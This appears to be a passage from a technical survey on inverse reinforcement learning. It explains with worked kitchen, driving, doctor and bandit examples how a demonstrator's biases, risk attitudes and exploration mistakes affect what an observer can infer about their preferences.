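Chan and colleagues then moved to a driving simulator. A car has to merge into the right-hand lane, which already holds two slower cars, while keeping close to its target speed. The demonstrator plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first action of the plan, and plans again. The observer knows how far ahead the demonstrator plans, but not how much weight the demonstrator gives to speed. It considers four possible weights: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

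| Measure | Horizon of 3 | Horizon of 5 | Horizon of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely candidates, the observer's uncertainty started at ln 4, or 1.386, as the kitchen assistant's did. Watching the driver with the longest horizon reduced it only to 1.383, so the observer learned almost nothing. That driver merged between the two cars whatever the true weight was. Drivers with shorter horizons also merged there if they cared little about speed, but if they cared enough, they left the road to overtake the front car.

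The other two log losses fit this description closely. If one of the four weights leads to overtaking, the average log loss is 0.824, as it was for the kitchen assistant whose four candidates split three to one. If two do, it is ln 2, or 0.693. The drivers with horizons of 5 and 3 seem to have split the candidates in these two ways.

The last two rows of the table come from a different method, which searches for a single best-fitting set of weights. The cosine similarity compares the recovered weights with the true ones. The return is what a car earns under the true reward function when it optimises the recovered weights, scaled so that an optimal car scores 1 and a car that goes straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. Chan and colleagues started the search from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck on a poor answer. Even so, the weights recovered from the driver with the longest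 horizon pointed in a very different direction from the true ones.

The driver with a horizon of 3 led to the most accurate weights, but the car trained on the weights from a horizon of 5 drove better. How much an observer has learned therefore depends partly on how the answer will be used. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes judging evidence by the worst loss the observer could still incur in a specific use, such as planning in a new environment. Log loss treats every confusion between two reward functions as equally serious, even if it would never change a decision.

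The driving results also depend on some convenient choices. The simulated drivers do not choose at random, so Chan and colleagues had to invent a probability formula before they could apply Bayes' rule. The simulation moves in steps of a tenth of a second, so even a horizon of 7 apparently covers less than a second. The experiment compares drivers with different degrees of short-sightedness and includes no fully rational driver.

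### Why some biases reveal and others conceal

These results have a simple explanation when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state. Each candidate reward function then leads to exactly one policy. Candidates that lead to the same policy form a group, and the observer learns only which group contains the true reward function. The mutual information equals the entropy of the policy, which is largest when there are many groups of equal size and zero when there is only one. Behaviour is therefore informative to the extent that it varies with the reward function, whether or not it is optimal.

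In Chan and colleagues' Proposition 1, one action earns θ in every state and all the others earn nothing, so a rational person always takes that action and reveals nothing about θ. An irrational person could instead follow a different policy for each value of θ. With three states and two actions, there are eight possible policies. A person for whom θ = 5 could follow the fifth policy on a list, and an observer with the same list would know θ exactly. The mutual information is then ln 8, the maximum for eight candidate values, compared with zero for the rational person. Adding states can make this gap arbitrarily large.

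Chan and colleagues call this kind of irrationality artificial and contrived. The person gives up reward only to send a signal, and no known human bias works like that. The proposition shows that rational behaviour is not necessarily the most informative. Only the experiments provide evidence on whether impatience or optimism makes a person's preferences easier to infer.

A demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given state can also reveal only a limited amount. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A| to the power |S| such policies, so the policy can carry at most |S| × ln |A| nats of information. The kitchen has one state and three drinks, so the limit is ln 3, or 1.099 nats. Identifying one of four equally likely candidates takes ln 4, or 1.386 nats, so no bias could make a single fixed choice enough to identify the right one. Boltzmann noise has no such limit, because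 its choice probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

Whether a bias helps an observer infer someone's preferences depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose a person can have one of two snacks, one two steps to their left and the other six steps to their right. Each snack is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 to them, and the observer considers all 25 combinations equally likely. A rational person who doesn't mind the walk takes the better snack, or the nearer one if they are equal. They go left in 15 of the 25 cases, and their choice carries 0.673 nats of information. A person who looks only three steps ahead goes left whenever the near snack is worth more than 0, and otherwise goes right. They go left in 20 cases, and their choice carries only 0.500 nats, so here short-sightedness makes the person's preferences harder to infer.

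If the observer already knows that the far snack is worth 4 and the near one is worth less, the short-sighted person's choice becomes the more informative one. The rational person always goes right, so their choice carries no information. The short-sighted person goes left unless the near snack is worthless, so their choice carries 0.562. Chan and colleagues' gridworld example is similar, since the larger reward was known to be 4. Their gridworld also let the demonstrator start from any patch of ice, so a reward out of sight from one starting point could be within reach from another.

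The same bias can also reveal a preference in one situation and hide it in another. Suppose a person with one of the two sets of drink values that were hard to tell apart, (3, 2, 0) and (3, 2.9, 0), chooses between a cup of coffee and a machine that dispenses either tea or water.

| Person | Machine gives tea 50% of the time | Machine gives tea 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Coffee under both sets | Machine if coffee is worth 2, coffee if it is worth 2.9 |
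| Optimist, ω = 1 | Machine if coffee is worth 2, coffee if it is worth 2.9 | Machine under both sets |
| Optimist, ω = 3.16 | Machine under both sets | Machine under both sets |

With the 50% machine, the mild optimist expects 2.86 from the gamble, which falls between the two possible values of coffee, so their choice shows which value is correct. The rational person expects 1.5 and takes the coffee either way. With the 80% machine, the rational person expects 2.4 and their choice reveals the value of coffee, whereas the mild optimist expects 2.96 and always gambles. The strong optimist is so sure of getting tea that the observer learns nothing from their choice with either machine. An ω of 3.16 did best in the random decision problems but is too strong here, and there is no reason to expect one strength of bias to be best in every problem.

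A bias can even make a whole class of preferences impossible to infer from behaviour. The person from the kitchen who considers only rewards within the next minute takes the coffee that is ready, whether the tea that needs four minutes is worth 3 or 300 to them. An observer with a perfect model of how this person chooses would know that their behaviour gives no evidence of how much they value the tea, and would be left with its prior.

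### What a known bias leaves open

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the observer chose from a short list of candidate reward functions. A known bias looks less helpful when the observer considers every possible reward function, as in principle it should. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). They note that extensive behavioural science research supports hyperbolic discounting over a constant discount rate as a description of people.

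Knowing how someone discounts future rewards is not enough to predict what they will do. In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefit of 30 comes one step later. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worth starting. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. A resolute person buys it and sticks to the plan. All three have the same rewards and the same discounting, so the observer also has to know how the person deals with their own future impatience.

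Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who also knows this, and who knows the β of the Boltzmann noise in the person's choices, can fail to learn what the person ought to do. Their Theorem 9 covers nearly all environments in which every episode ends after a limited number of steps. If the ideal discount rate is γ and the person gives the next step a different weight, then for any reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under γ.

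The kitchen example shows why. Suppose tea is worth 3 after a one-step wait, coffee is worth 2 immediately, and the wait itself is worth 0. With an ideal discount factor of 0.9, the tea is worth 2.7, so the person should wait. But their actual discount factor is 0.5, so they value the tea at 1.5 and usually take the coffee. A second person gets 1 from the wait itself, 1 from the tea and 2 from the coffee. With a discount factor of 0.5, they value waiting for tea at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so they behave identically to the first person. With the ideal factor of 0.9, however, waiting is worth 1.9, so they should take the coffee. An observer that knows a person's discount factor exactly and watches them forever therefore cannot tell whether they would be better off waiting.

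This is potential shaping with the wrong discount rate. The ambiguity is harmless when the person discounts at the ideal rate, but it matters when the person is impatient, even though their behaviour leaves a similar amount about their preferences undetermined.

This ambiguity does not make Chan and colleagues' experiments wrong, because their results support a comparison with perfect choosers, whose behaviour is more ambiguous still. But an observer with 64 candidate sets of preferences, or four that differ only in how much a driver cares about speed, never has to consider whether the demonstrator enjoys waiting. How much an observer can learn from a short-sighted person in practice depends on whether the observer has good reason to exclude such explanations.

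### Rational demonstrators in several environments

Another limit of the comparison is that every demonstrator faced one fixed environment at a time. Watching people in more than one environment also removes ambiguity, and it does not require them to be biased. In the kitchen, a second person with the same tastes and a discount rate of 0.9 would be enough. At β = 1, the logarithm of the ratio of tea to coffee is 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 for this patient person and −0.5 for the impatient one. The value of waiting and the value of coffee affect both numbers equally, so subtracting one number from the other cancels them and leaves 0.4 × tea = 1.2, which means tea must be worth 3. The patient person's 0.7 also rules out the alternative in which the person enjoys waiting, because that would give a logarithm of −0.1.

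Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers two demonstrators who share a reward function but have different discount rates, or live in environments where actions have different effects. If the two situations differ enough, the demonstrators' policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 unknown rewards. The three choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only two are free. One policy therefore gives only 20 independent numbers, and a second gives 20 more.

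If the two situations are too alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies cause large errors in the inferred rewards. With discount rates of 0.90 and 0.89, the subtraction would leave 0.01 × tea = 0.03, and an error of 0.01 in the difference would change the inferred value of tea by 1.

The demonstrators in this theorem choose imperfectly because they receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, so the observer benefits from noise as well as variety. Amin and Singh found that strictly optimal demonstrators can be nearly as revealing if the observer can redesign the environment. They also show that when the observer is limited to a fixed set of environments, choosing the one expected to provide the most information at each step is close to the best possible strategy.

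So a biased demonstrator has an advantage over a rational one only when the observer is limited to a single environment. A known bias and a new environment help for much the same reason, as the kitchen example suggests. The impatient person can be described as a biased planner or as a rational one with a different discount rate, and the arithmetic is the same. But changing the environment requires control over the setting, which most observers lack, while using a bias requires an accurate account of how the person thinks.

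### Knowing how much people lose, but not why

Another line of work assumes only that the observer knows roughly how much a person's mistakes reduce their reward, not what causes them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an optimal demonstrator alongside others who share the same reward function but perform less well. Its example is a racing team that can observe professionals, test drivers and young talents. For each weaker driver, the observer knows an upper limit ξ on how much less reward they obtain than the best driver.

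In the kitchen, the expert always takes tea, which leaves (3, 2, 0), (3, 0, 2) and (3, 2.9, 0) as candidates. Suppose a colleague with the same tastes always takes coffee, and the observer knows that this choice loses at most 1.5 per cup compared with tea. Coffee must then be worth at least 1.5, which rules out (3, 0, 2). The assistant can now pour coffee when the tea runs out, which it could not have learned to do from even a year of the expert's perfect choices.

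Poiani and colleagues show that the constraint is strongest when the weaker demonstrator behaves very differently from the expert but does almost as well. A demonstrator who copies the expert adds no information, and neither does one whose losses might be enormous. The constraint also weakens if the person seldom makes the mistake. If the colleague takes coffee only every other morning and loses at most 1.5 per morning on average, they could lose as much as 3 each time they take it, and (3, 0, 2) is possible again. Observing the extra demonstrators also takes data, and the amount needed can rise steeply if some of them choose very unpredictably.

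The obvious objection is that ξ is itself information about the reward function. An observer who knows that a colleague loses at most 1.5 in reward by taking coffee already knows something about how the colleague values tea and coffee. In motor racing, that knowledge might come from lap times, which are a reasonably good measure of what drivers want, but most human choices have no comparable measure.

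*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement for an expert. Each demonstrator has a stated limit on how much they lose, and the observer rules out every reward function under which any demonstrator would exceed their limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of remaining reward functions, and the true one always stays in it if the limits are right. A new demonstrator is particularly useful if they lose little by doing something none of the others did.

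Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, some of which are shortcuts to the goal. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked as if the others did not exist, so none came close to the best route. The error in the recovered rewards was measured by how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under those rewards, with 0 being ideal. This error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. A standard method that treats departures from the best route as random noise barely improved, going from 0.564 to 0.550, because it learned to reward whatever the demonstrators did most often. In this case the gain came from the demonstrators knowing about different portals, so 20 copies of the same demonstrator would have added nothing.

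These methods still need someone to supply the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest that an observer who lacks them should start with generous limits and tighten them gradually, checking how robust the results are. A limit that is too tight can rule out the true reward function, and further data cannot then recover it.

### Asking people to be short-sighted

All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated, and Chan and colleagues gave their observer the type and exact strength of each bias. They describe the work as an analysis, not a practical algorithm, and agree that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it.

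Chan and colleagues also suggest that, if short-sighted behaviour is easier to interpret, people demonstrating a task to a robot could deliberately plan only a few steps ahead. Instructing them to do so would also make their bias easier to predict. Chan and colleagues did not try this with real people, and someone told to think three steps ahead may not do so in the way the formula assumes. The demonstrations would also have to take place somewhere safe, because the short-sighted drivers in the driving simulator revealed how much they cared about speed by going off the road.

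## What choices under uncertainty and risk reveal

People can sometimes reveal how much they care about different outcomes by choosing before they know what will happen, even when they choose well. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study people who make a series of separate yes-or-no decisions, often without being sure which answer is right. From these decisions, an observer tries to infer how bad the person considers each kind of mistake. Other researchers had proposed this approach, called inverse decision theory, in the mid-2000s for doctors who choose treatments based on a few test results.

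Suppose an official must decide whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would order quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing about how the official weighs public health against freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities will make different decisions.

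### The emergency doctor

Laidlaw and Russell's main example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating the patient has an average loss of (1 − q)c, and not treating them has an average loss of q(1 − c). The doctor therefore treats when q ≥ c, because treating is then at least as good as not treating.

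If she starts treating at a probability of 0.2, she counts a missed attack as four times as bad as a needless treatment, since 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A single number is enough because only the extra loss from each mistake affects her decision. Suppose the losses are 0 for sending a healthy patient home, 3 for treating one, 10 for treating a real heart attack and 22 for missing one. A needless treatment then adds 3 and a missed attack adds 12, so the threshold is c = 3 / (3 + 12) = 0.2.

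An observer who can work out q from each patient's chart can estimate c by finding the value of q at which the doctor starts treating. If she treats a patient at 0.23 and sends another home at 0.18, c is somewhere between the two. But if every diagnosis is certain, q is always 0 or 1, so a doctor with c = 0.2 and a doctor with c = 0.9 both treat every heart attack and nobody else. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably estimate c from such decisions, however many the observer sees.

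When there is enough uncertainty, the number of decisions the observer needs is at most

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

where ε is the largest acceptable error in c, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger one. The density p_c describes how many patients are close to the doctor's threshold. At least a share p_c ε of all patients must have a probability within ε above c, and at least the same share must be within ε below it. The observer only needs to see one patient from each of these two groups. The chance that m patients include nobody from one of them is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−m p_c ε). Setting this equal to δ/2 for each group gives the formula.

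Suppose patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so p_c is 1. To find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the observer needs ln(40) / 0.05, or about 74 decisions. If the true c is 0.2, an estimate of 0.15 would mean that the doctor considers a missed attack 5.7 times as bad as a needless treatment, and an estimate of 0.25 would mean 3 times as bad. If nine patients in ten have a certain diagnosis and the rest are spread evenly, p_c falls to 0.1 and the observer needs about 740 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

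Halving the error takes twice as many decisions here, but four times as many for an observer who estimates preferences from the frequency of random mistakes. However, the method requires the doctor to be completely consistent. If she treats a patient at 0.15 and sends one home at 0.25, no value of c fits. She is probably most likely to be inconsistent with patients close to her threshold, the ones the observer most needs to see. Laidlaw and Russell describe this as a trade-off between making decisions easy for the person and making preferences easy to identify.

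### A doctor who ignores some of the evidence

An overworked doctor might be systematically suboptimal because she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignores the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose she sends home a patient whose chance of a heart attack is 60% based on the full chart but only 15% based on blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who assumes she read the ECG concludes that c is above 0.6, meaning that she considers a needless treatment worse than a missed attack. An observer who knows she ignored it concludes only that c is above 0.15.

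Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.7 shows that an observer who knows which evidence the doctor ignores can still recover c to any precision. The observer recalculates each patient's probability from the evidence the doctor uses and looks for her threshold among the results. The formula for the number of decisions needed is the same as before, except that p_c now describes the distribution of the recalculated probabilities. The theorem also requires that raising c can only turn decisions to treat into decisions not to treat. This is always true of a doctor who makes the best use of a limited set of facts.

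The theorem implies that mistakes can be informative. If the ECG settles every diagnosis, a doctor who reads it reveals nothing about c, but one who ignores it still faces uncertainty, so her decisions reveal c exactly. Ignoring the ECG also leads her to treat some patients wrongly. When the ECG leaves some doubt, a doctor who ignores it gives the observer no general advantage.

If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, it has to work out both her threshold and which evidence she uses. Theorem 4.10 shows that this is still possible under a further condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore takes up to 25 times as many decisions instead of 5 times as many. The number needed also increases with the variety of rules the doctor might be using, but if she relies on just a few facts, it grows only with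 the logarithm of the number of facts in the chart.

The further condition concerns rules that use other evidence but treat almost the same patients as the doctor's rule. It requires that the disagreement between the two kinds of rule grow only gradually as c changes. If they agree perfectly at the doctor's true c, they must be able to agree perfectly at every other c too.

Laidlaw and Russell give an example of what can happen otherwise. Suppose that two test readings always have the same sign. One doctor looks only at the first reading and has c = 0.4, while another looks only at the second and has c = 0.6. At a reading of zero, the probability of a heart attack is 0.4 according to the first test and 0.6 according to the second, so both doctors treat exactly the patients with positive readings. No number of decisions would distinguish them, even though the first doctor considers a missed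 attack 1.5 times as bad as a needless treatment and the second considers a needless treatment 1.5 times as bad as a missed attack.

Knowing that the doctor is close to optimal also isn't enough to determine c exactly. Suppose that patients' probabilities are spread evenly and she starts treating at 0.2. If her true c is 0.3, her average loss is only 0.005 per patient, because few patients fall between the two thresholds and the mistakes on them are minor. An observer who knows only that her average loss is at most 0.005 can't tell whether her c is 0.2 or 0.3. Recovering c exactly requires knowing what form her errors take, or at least having a suitable list of possible forms.

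### Gambles as a measure of strength

Laidlaw and Russell point out that decisions under uncertainty amount to choices between lotteries. Economists have long used lotteries to measure preferences, and the kitchen example shows how. Suppose a person values tea at 3 and water at 0, and the observer wants to know how much they value coffee. The person can have coffee for certain or use the faulty machine, which dispenses tea with probability p and water otherwise, so it is worth 3p on average. If the person is indifferent when p is two-thirds, coffee must be worth 3 × 2/3 = 2.

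The observer can find this point quickly by adjusting the odds. At p = 1/2 the person takes the coffee, so it is worth more than 1.5. At p = 3/4 they use the machine, so the coffee is worth less than 2.25. Each further choice halves the remaining range, which is less than 0.1 wide after five choices in total. An observer relying on random mistakes would need about 510 choices between tea and coffee for similar precision, even at β = 1.

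The person in this example is fully rational, yet their choices reveal the distances between drinks once the menu includes suitable gambles, just as the choices of a doctor who uses all the evidence reveal c. The extra information about preferences comes from the uncertain situation, not from irrationality. Like choice frequencies, though, choices between gambles can't show whether one person cares more about their drinks than another does.

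### What caution looks like to an observer who ignores it

The coffee calculation assumes that people value a gamble at its average. Someone who dislikes gambling might insist on a two-thirds chance of tea before giving up a coffee worth only 1.5 to them. An observer who assumes they are risk-neutral would then overestimate how much they like coffee.

The same thing can happen with a cautious driver. Suppose hanging back from the car ahead means a loss of 4 units of utility from the delay. Following closely means no loss unless the car ahead brakes, which happens 30% of the time and leads to a scraped bumper, a loss of 10. The average loss from following closely is 3, so a risk-neutral driver would do it, but this driver hangs back. A risk-neutral observer who knows the loss from the delay concludes that the driver's loss from a scraped bumper must be at least 4 / 0.3, or about 13.3. If the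 observer later had to choose between a certain scrape and a detour with a loss of 12, it would take the detour, although the driver would prefer the scrape.

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, proposed a way to allow for caution of this kind. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended it to longer sequences of decisions. In both papers, the driver has a set P of probability distributions in mind and judges each action by its worst average cost across the set:

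ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over all q in P

Here Z is the uncertain cost, and E_q[Z] is its average if the probabilities are q. The driver is risk-neutral if P contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst outcome if P contains every possible distribution. A driver who allows for any chance of braking from 50% to 85% would put the cost of following closely at 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, and would hang back.

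Researchers call a way of assessing risk coherent if it meets four conditions, and any coherent assessment takes this form. An action that never costs more than another must not be assessed as riskier. Adding a fixed cost raises the assessment by the same amount, and doubling all costs doubles it. The assessment of two risks together is never higher than the sum of their separate assessments.

These models also explain the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, while another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn both when red wins $10 and when black does. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both choices. But if a person thinks that 40% to 60% of its balls are red and judges each bet by its worst case, a bet on either colour is worth $4 with the second urn and $5 with the first.

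When the costs are known, the observer starts with every possible probability distribution and uses each observed action to rule some out. If the model is right, this never rules out a distribution in the driver's set. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, Majumdar and colleagues closely recovered the set from about 20 choices.

Inferring the costs as well is harder because choices depend on probability multiplied by cost. A 30% chance of losing 28.3 and an 85% chance of losing 10 both contribute about 8.5. The observer may be able to separate probability from cost because the same few costs apply to many different outcomes, but Singh and colleagues can't guarantee an exact separation.

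### Ten people in a driving game

Both papers tested the method on ten people who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Majumdar and colleagues gave them a joystick, while Singh and colleagues used a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the simulator, the lead car made a new random move every 1.5 seconds. It had a 30% chance each of carrying on, speeding up or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. The experimenters told participants about these moves but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it.

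One cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind, while another, whom the model classed as risk-neutral, stayed about three behind. The model inferred that the cautious driver treated the 30% chance of braking as somewhere between 50% and 85%. Its average error in predicting the distance between the cars was 22% lower than a risk-neutral model's for the cautious driver, but only 2.6% lower for the risk-neutral driver. Across all ten people, the improvement averaged about 11%.

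Singh and colleagues also report what each model inferred about the preferences of the cautious driver and of another who often braked early.

| Weight on | Cautious driver, risk-sensitive model | Cautious driver, risk-neutral model | Early braker, risk-sensitive model | Early braker, risk-neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not getting too close | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Not falling too far behind | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
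| Matching the other car's speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Accelerating smoothly | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

For the early braker, the risk-neutral model put 2.5 times as much weight on not getting too close and only about a third as much on not falling behind. As one would expect, it wrongly attributed early braking to a dislike of being near the other car instead of to uncertainty about what that car would do.

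For the cautious driver, the weights were mostly similar, but the risk-neutral model predicted worse. At one point the driver braked when the cars were close. The risk-sensitive model gave braking a probability of about 89%, while the risk-neutral model favoured getting closer. The risk-sensitive model sometimes predicted worse than the risk-neutral one, mainly when the cars were far apart and little was at stake.

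Nobody knows these drivers' true weights, so the experiment can't show directly that the risk-sensitive estimates are closer to what the drivers wanted. The better predictions are evidence that they are, but those predictions come from only ten people, with one minute of test driving each.

### A separate function for attitudes to risk

An alternative is to leave the probabilities alone and change how the person values the outcomes. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses a reward function to describe the task and a separate utility function U to describe the person's attitude to risk. The person maximises the average of U applied to the total reward from the whole task. If U is a straight line, they are risk-neutral. If U flattens as the total grows, each extra reward adds less utility, so they avoid risk. If U gets steeper,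 they seek risk.

In this model a person's choice can depend on what they have already won. Someone with nothing might take a certain €50 over a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing, but accept the gamble if they already have €1,000. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step problem, depending on their winnings so far. Ten let past winnings affect their choices, which is evidence against most earlier IRL models because they don't allow this. However, people could also take past winnings into account without maximising the average of any utility function.

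If nothing in the task is random, U has no effect on behaviour, because the person picks the largest total. The same problem arises with the doctor whose diagnoses are always certain. Randomness helps, but many versions of U can still fit the choices made in a single environment. Suppose the gamble pays €150 half the time, and set U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 150. A person who takes the certain €50 reveals only that U(50) is at least 75, so it could be 80 or 140. If the chance of winning rises to 70%, the gamble is worth 105, so the person should accept it if U(50) is 80 and refuse it if U(50) is 140.

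Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can affect every use they consider. Two utility functions that fit the same behaviour can predict entirely different choices when either the probabilities or the rewards change. They can also give different values for how bad a mistake is. With the original odds, taking the gamble would lower the person's expected utility by 5 if U(50) is 80 and by 65 if it is 140.

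Seeing the person in several environments helps because each can offer different odds. If the person becomes indifferent when the chance of winning is 60%, U(50) must be 0.6 × 150 = 90, by the same calculation that placed coffee at 2. Lazzati and Metelli prove that optimal choices in every possible environment would determine U completely. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related result for reward functions. If the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, the observer's inferences will carry over to new environments even if the rewards are not fully identified.

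Real observers see only a few environments, and creating more can be difficult. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) fits models of risk-taking to simulated ride-sharing passengers, among others. It warns that people might drop out if an observer exposes them to very risky options to learn more.

Lazzati and Metelli assume the reward function is known and leave open how to learn it together with the utility function U. The kitchen example shows why this is hard. Suppose a cautious person gets a reward of 3 from tea, 1.5 from coffee and 0 from water, with U(0) = 0, U(1.5) = 2 and U(3) = 3. They are indifferent between coffee and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of tea and a one-third chance of water. A risk-neutral person with rewards of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 0 for water would be too, and no gamble over single drinks would distinguish the two people.

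A choice without risk could distinguish the risk-neutral person from the cautious one, provided a second coffee adds as much reward as the first. The risk-neutral person would prefer two coffees, worth 4, to one tea. The cautious person would be indifferent, because two coffees give them a total reward of 3, the same as one tea.

### Whether caution is a mistake

A cautious person earns less on average than they could, so they are suboptimal if the reward function describes only the task, but they may be choosing perfectly if it also includes their attitude to risk. Researchers disagree about which description to use. Chan and colleagues treat pessimism about probabilities and loss aversion as biases. Loss aversion was part of the only bias that didn't help the observer in their random decision problems. Majumdar and colleagues also describe cautious people as giving extra weight to bad outcomes,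 but they present the four conditions for coherent risk as a standard of rationality. Lazzati and Metelli likewise use a utility function to represent caution as part of what the person wants.

A reasonable test is whether the person would still be cautious if they knew the odds. Suppose a driver stays six lengths behind a car that brakes 30% of the time. If they know the odds, they want a wide margin, and a car that drives for them should keep one. If they believe the chance is 70%, they would probably want to move closer after learning the truth. Singh and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these two cases, because the participants had to guess the probabilities from a few minutes of driving. The same problem arises with the emergency doctor if she treats patients whose risk she puts at 20% when it is really 10%. An observer using the true probabilities will conclude that she considers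 a missed attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment, instead of four.

Even when people know the odds, their choices may not reflect their preferences. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem, published by the economist Matthew Rabin in 2000, showing that if people maximise the average of a utility function, even slight caution over moderate amounts implies absurdly strong caution over large ones. Someone who turns down a favourable small bet might reconsider after seeing what that attitude implies for larger bets, in which case their original caution was partly an error. To find out, an observer would have to show them this implication and see whether they choose differently.

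## What a person's early mistakes reveal while they are still learning

The people in the earlier examples already knew how much they liked each option, but people often have to find out. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan gives the example of durian and coriander, which are hard to judge without trying them. Someone who samples several such foods will eat some they turn out to dislike. In hindsight those meals were mistakes, but they help an observer infer the person's preferences, because people tend to give up quickly on things they find awful and slowly on things they like almost as much as their favourite.

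Russell (1998) asked whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, answered this question for a simple kind of repeated choice and worked out how accurate the observer can be.

### The inverse bandit problem

The setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, a person picks one of several options and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. Each option's payoffs vary randomly around a fixed average that the person doesn't know. An option's gap is how far its average falls below the best option's.

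Regret is the total reward the person loses by not taking the best option every time:

regret = sum over options of (gap × expected number of tries)

Suppose a newcomer to the kitchen would get an average enjoyment of 0.8 from tea, 0.6 from coffee and 0.3 from water. If they take coffee 20 times and water 5 times while learning this, their regret is 20 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.5 = 6.5. A demonstrator has vanishing regret if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

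In the inverse bandit problem, the observer sees which option the person takes in each round but not the payoffs, and has to estimate how much the payoffs differ between options. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) described the same problem as a step towards helping people who are still learning what they want.

### What the moment of giving up shows

Suppose the newcomer explores by elimination. In each pass they try every remaining drink once. After n passes, they allow for an error in each drink's average of

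C(n) = √(2 ln T / n)

and they drop any drink whose average trails the leader's by at least 2C(n). The allowance is generous at first, when a low average might be bad luck, and narrows as they drink more cups.

An observer who knows this rule can estimate a drink's gap as 2C(n) at the pass when the person drops it. With 10,000 rounds, 2 ln T is 18.42. A drink dropped after 200 passes trails the best by about 2 × √(18.42 / 200) = 0.61, and one dropped after 1,000 passes trails by about 2 × √(18.42 / 1,000) = 0.27. This method is Procedure 1 in Guo and colleagues' paper. Their version has an extra setting that makes the person explore more, and the formula here uses the minimum value of that setting.

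The estimate works because the gap between the person's observed averages must have been very close to the threshold when they dropped the drink. After pass 199, the gap was below 0.609, or they would have dropped the drink then. After pass 200, it was at least 0.607. One more cup of each drink can move each average by at most 0.005, so the gap after pass 200 must lie between 0.607 and 0.619. Most of the remaining error comes from chance variation between cups. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of up to 0.05 after 200 tries of each drink, and up to 0.02 after 1,000.

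Since no gap can exceed 1, a person following this rule cannot drop anything before pass 74, however bad it tastes. Real people give up sooner, so an observer who applied this formula to them would get meaningless numbers.

### How much exploration the observer needs

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every demonstrator and every method of estimation. The observer's expected error for an option is at least

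(1/16) × min(1/√(expected number of tries), 1)

The less a person explores an option, the less anyone can learn about it from their choices. At 25 expected tries, the lower limit on the observer's error is 0.0125, and cutting it to a tenth takes 2,500 expected tries. The theorem is about two problems that differ only slightly in one option's average payoff, and the observer must make an error at least this large in at least one of them. The same limit holds even if the observer also sees every payoff.

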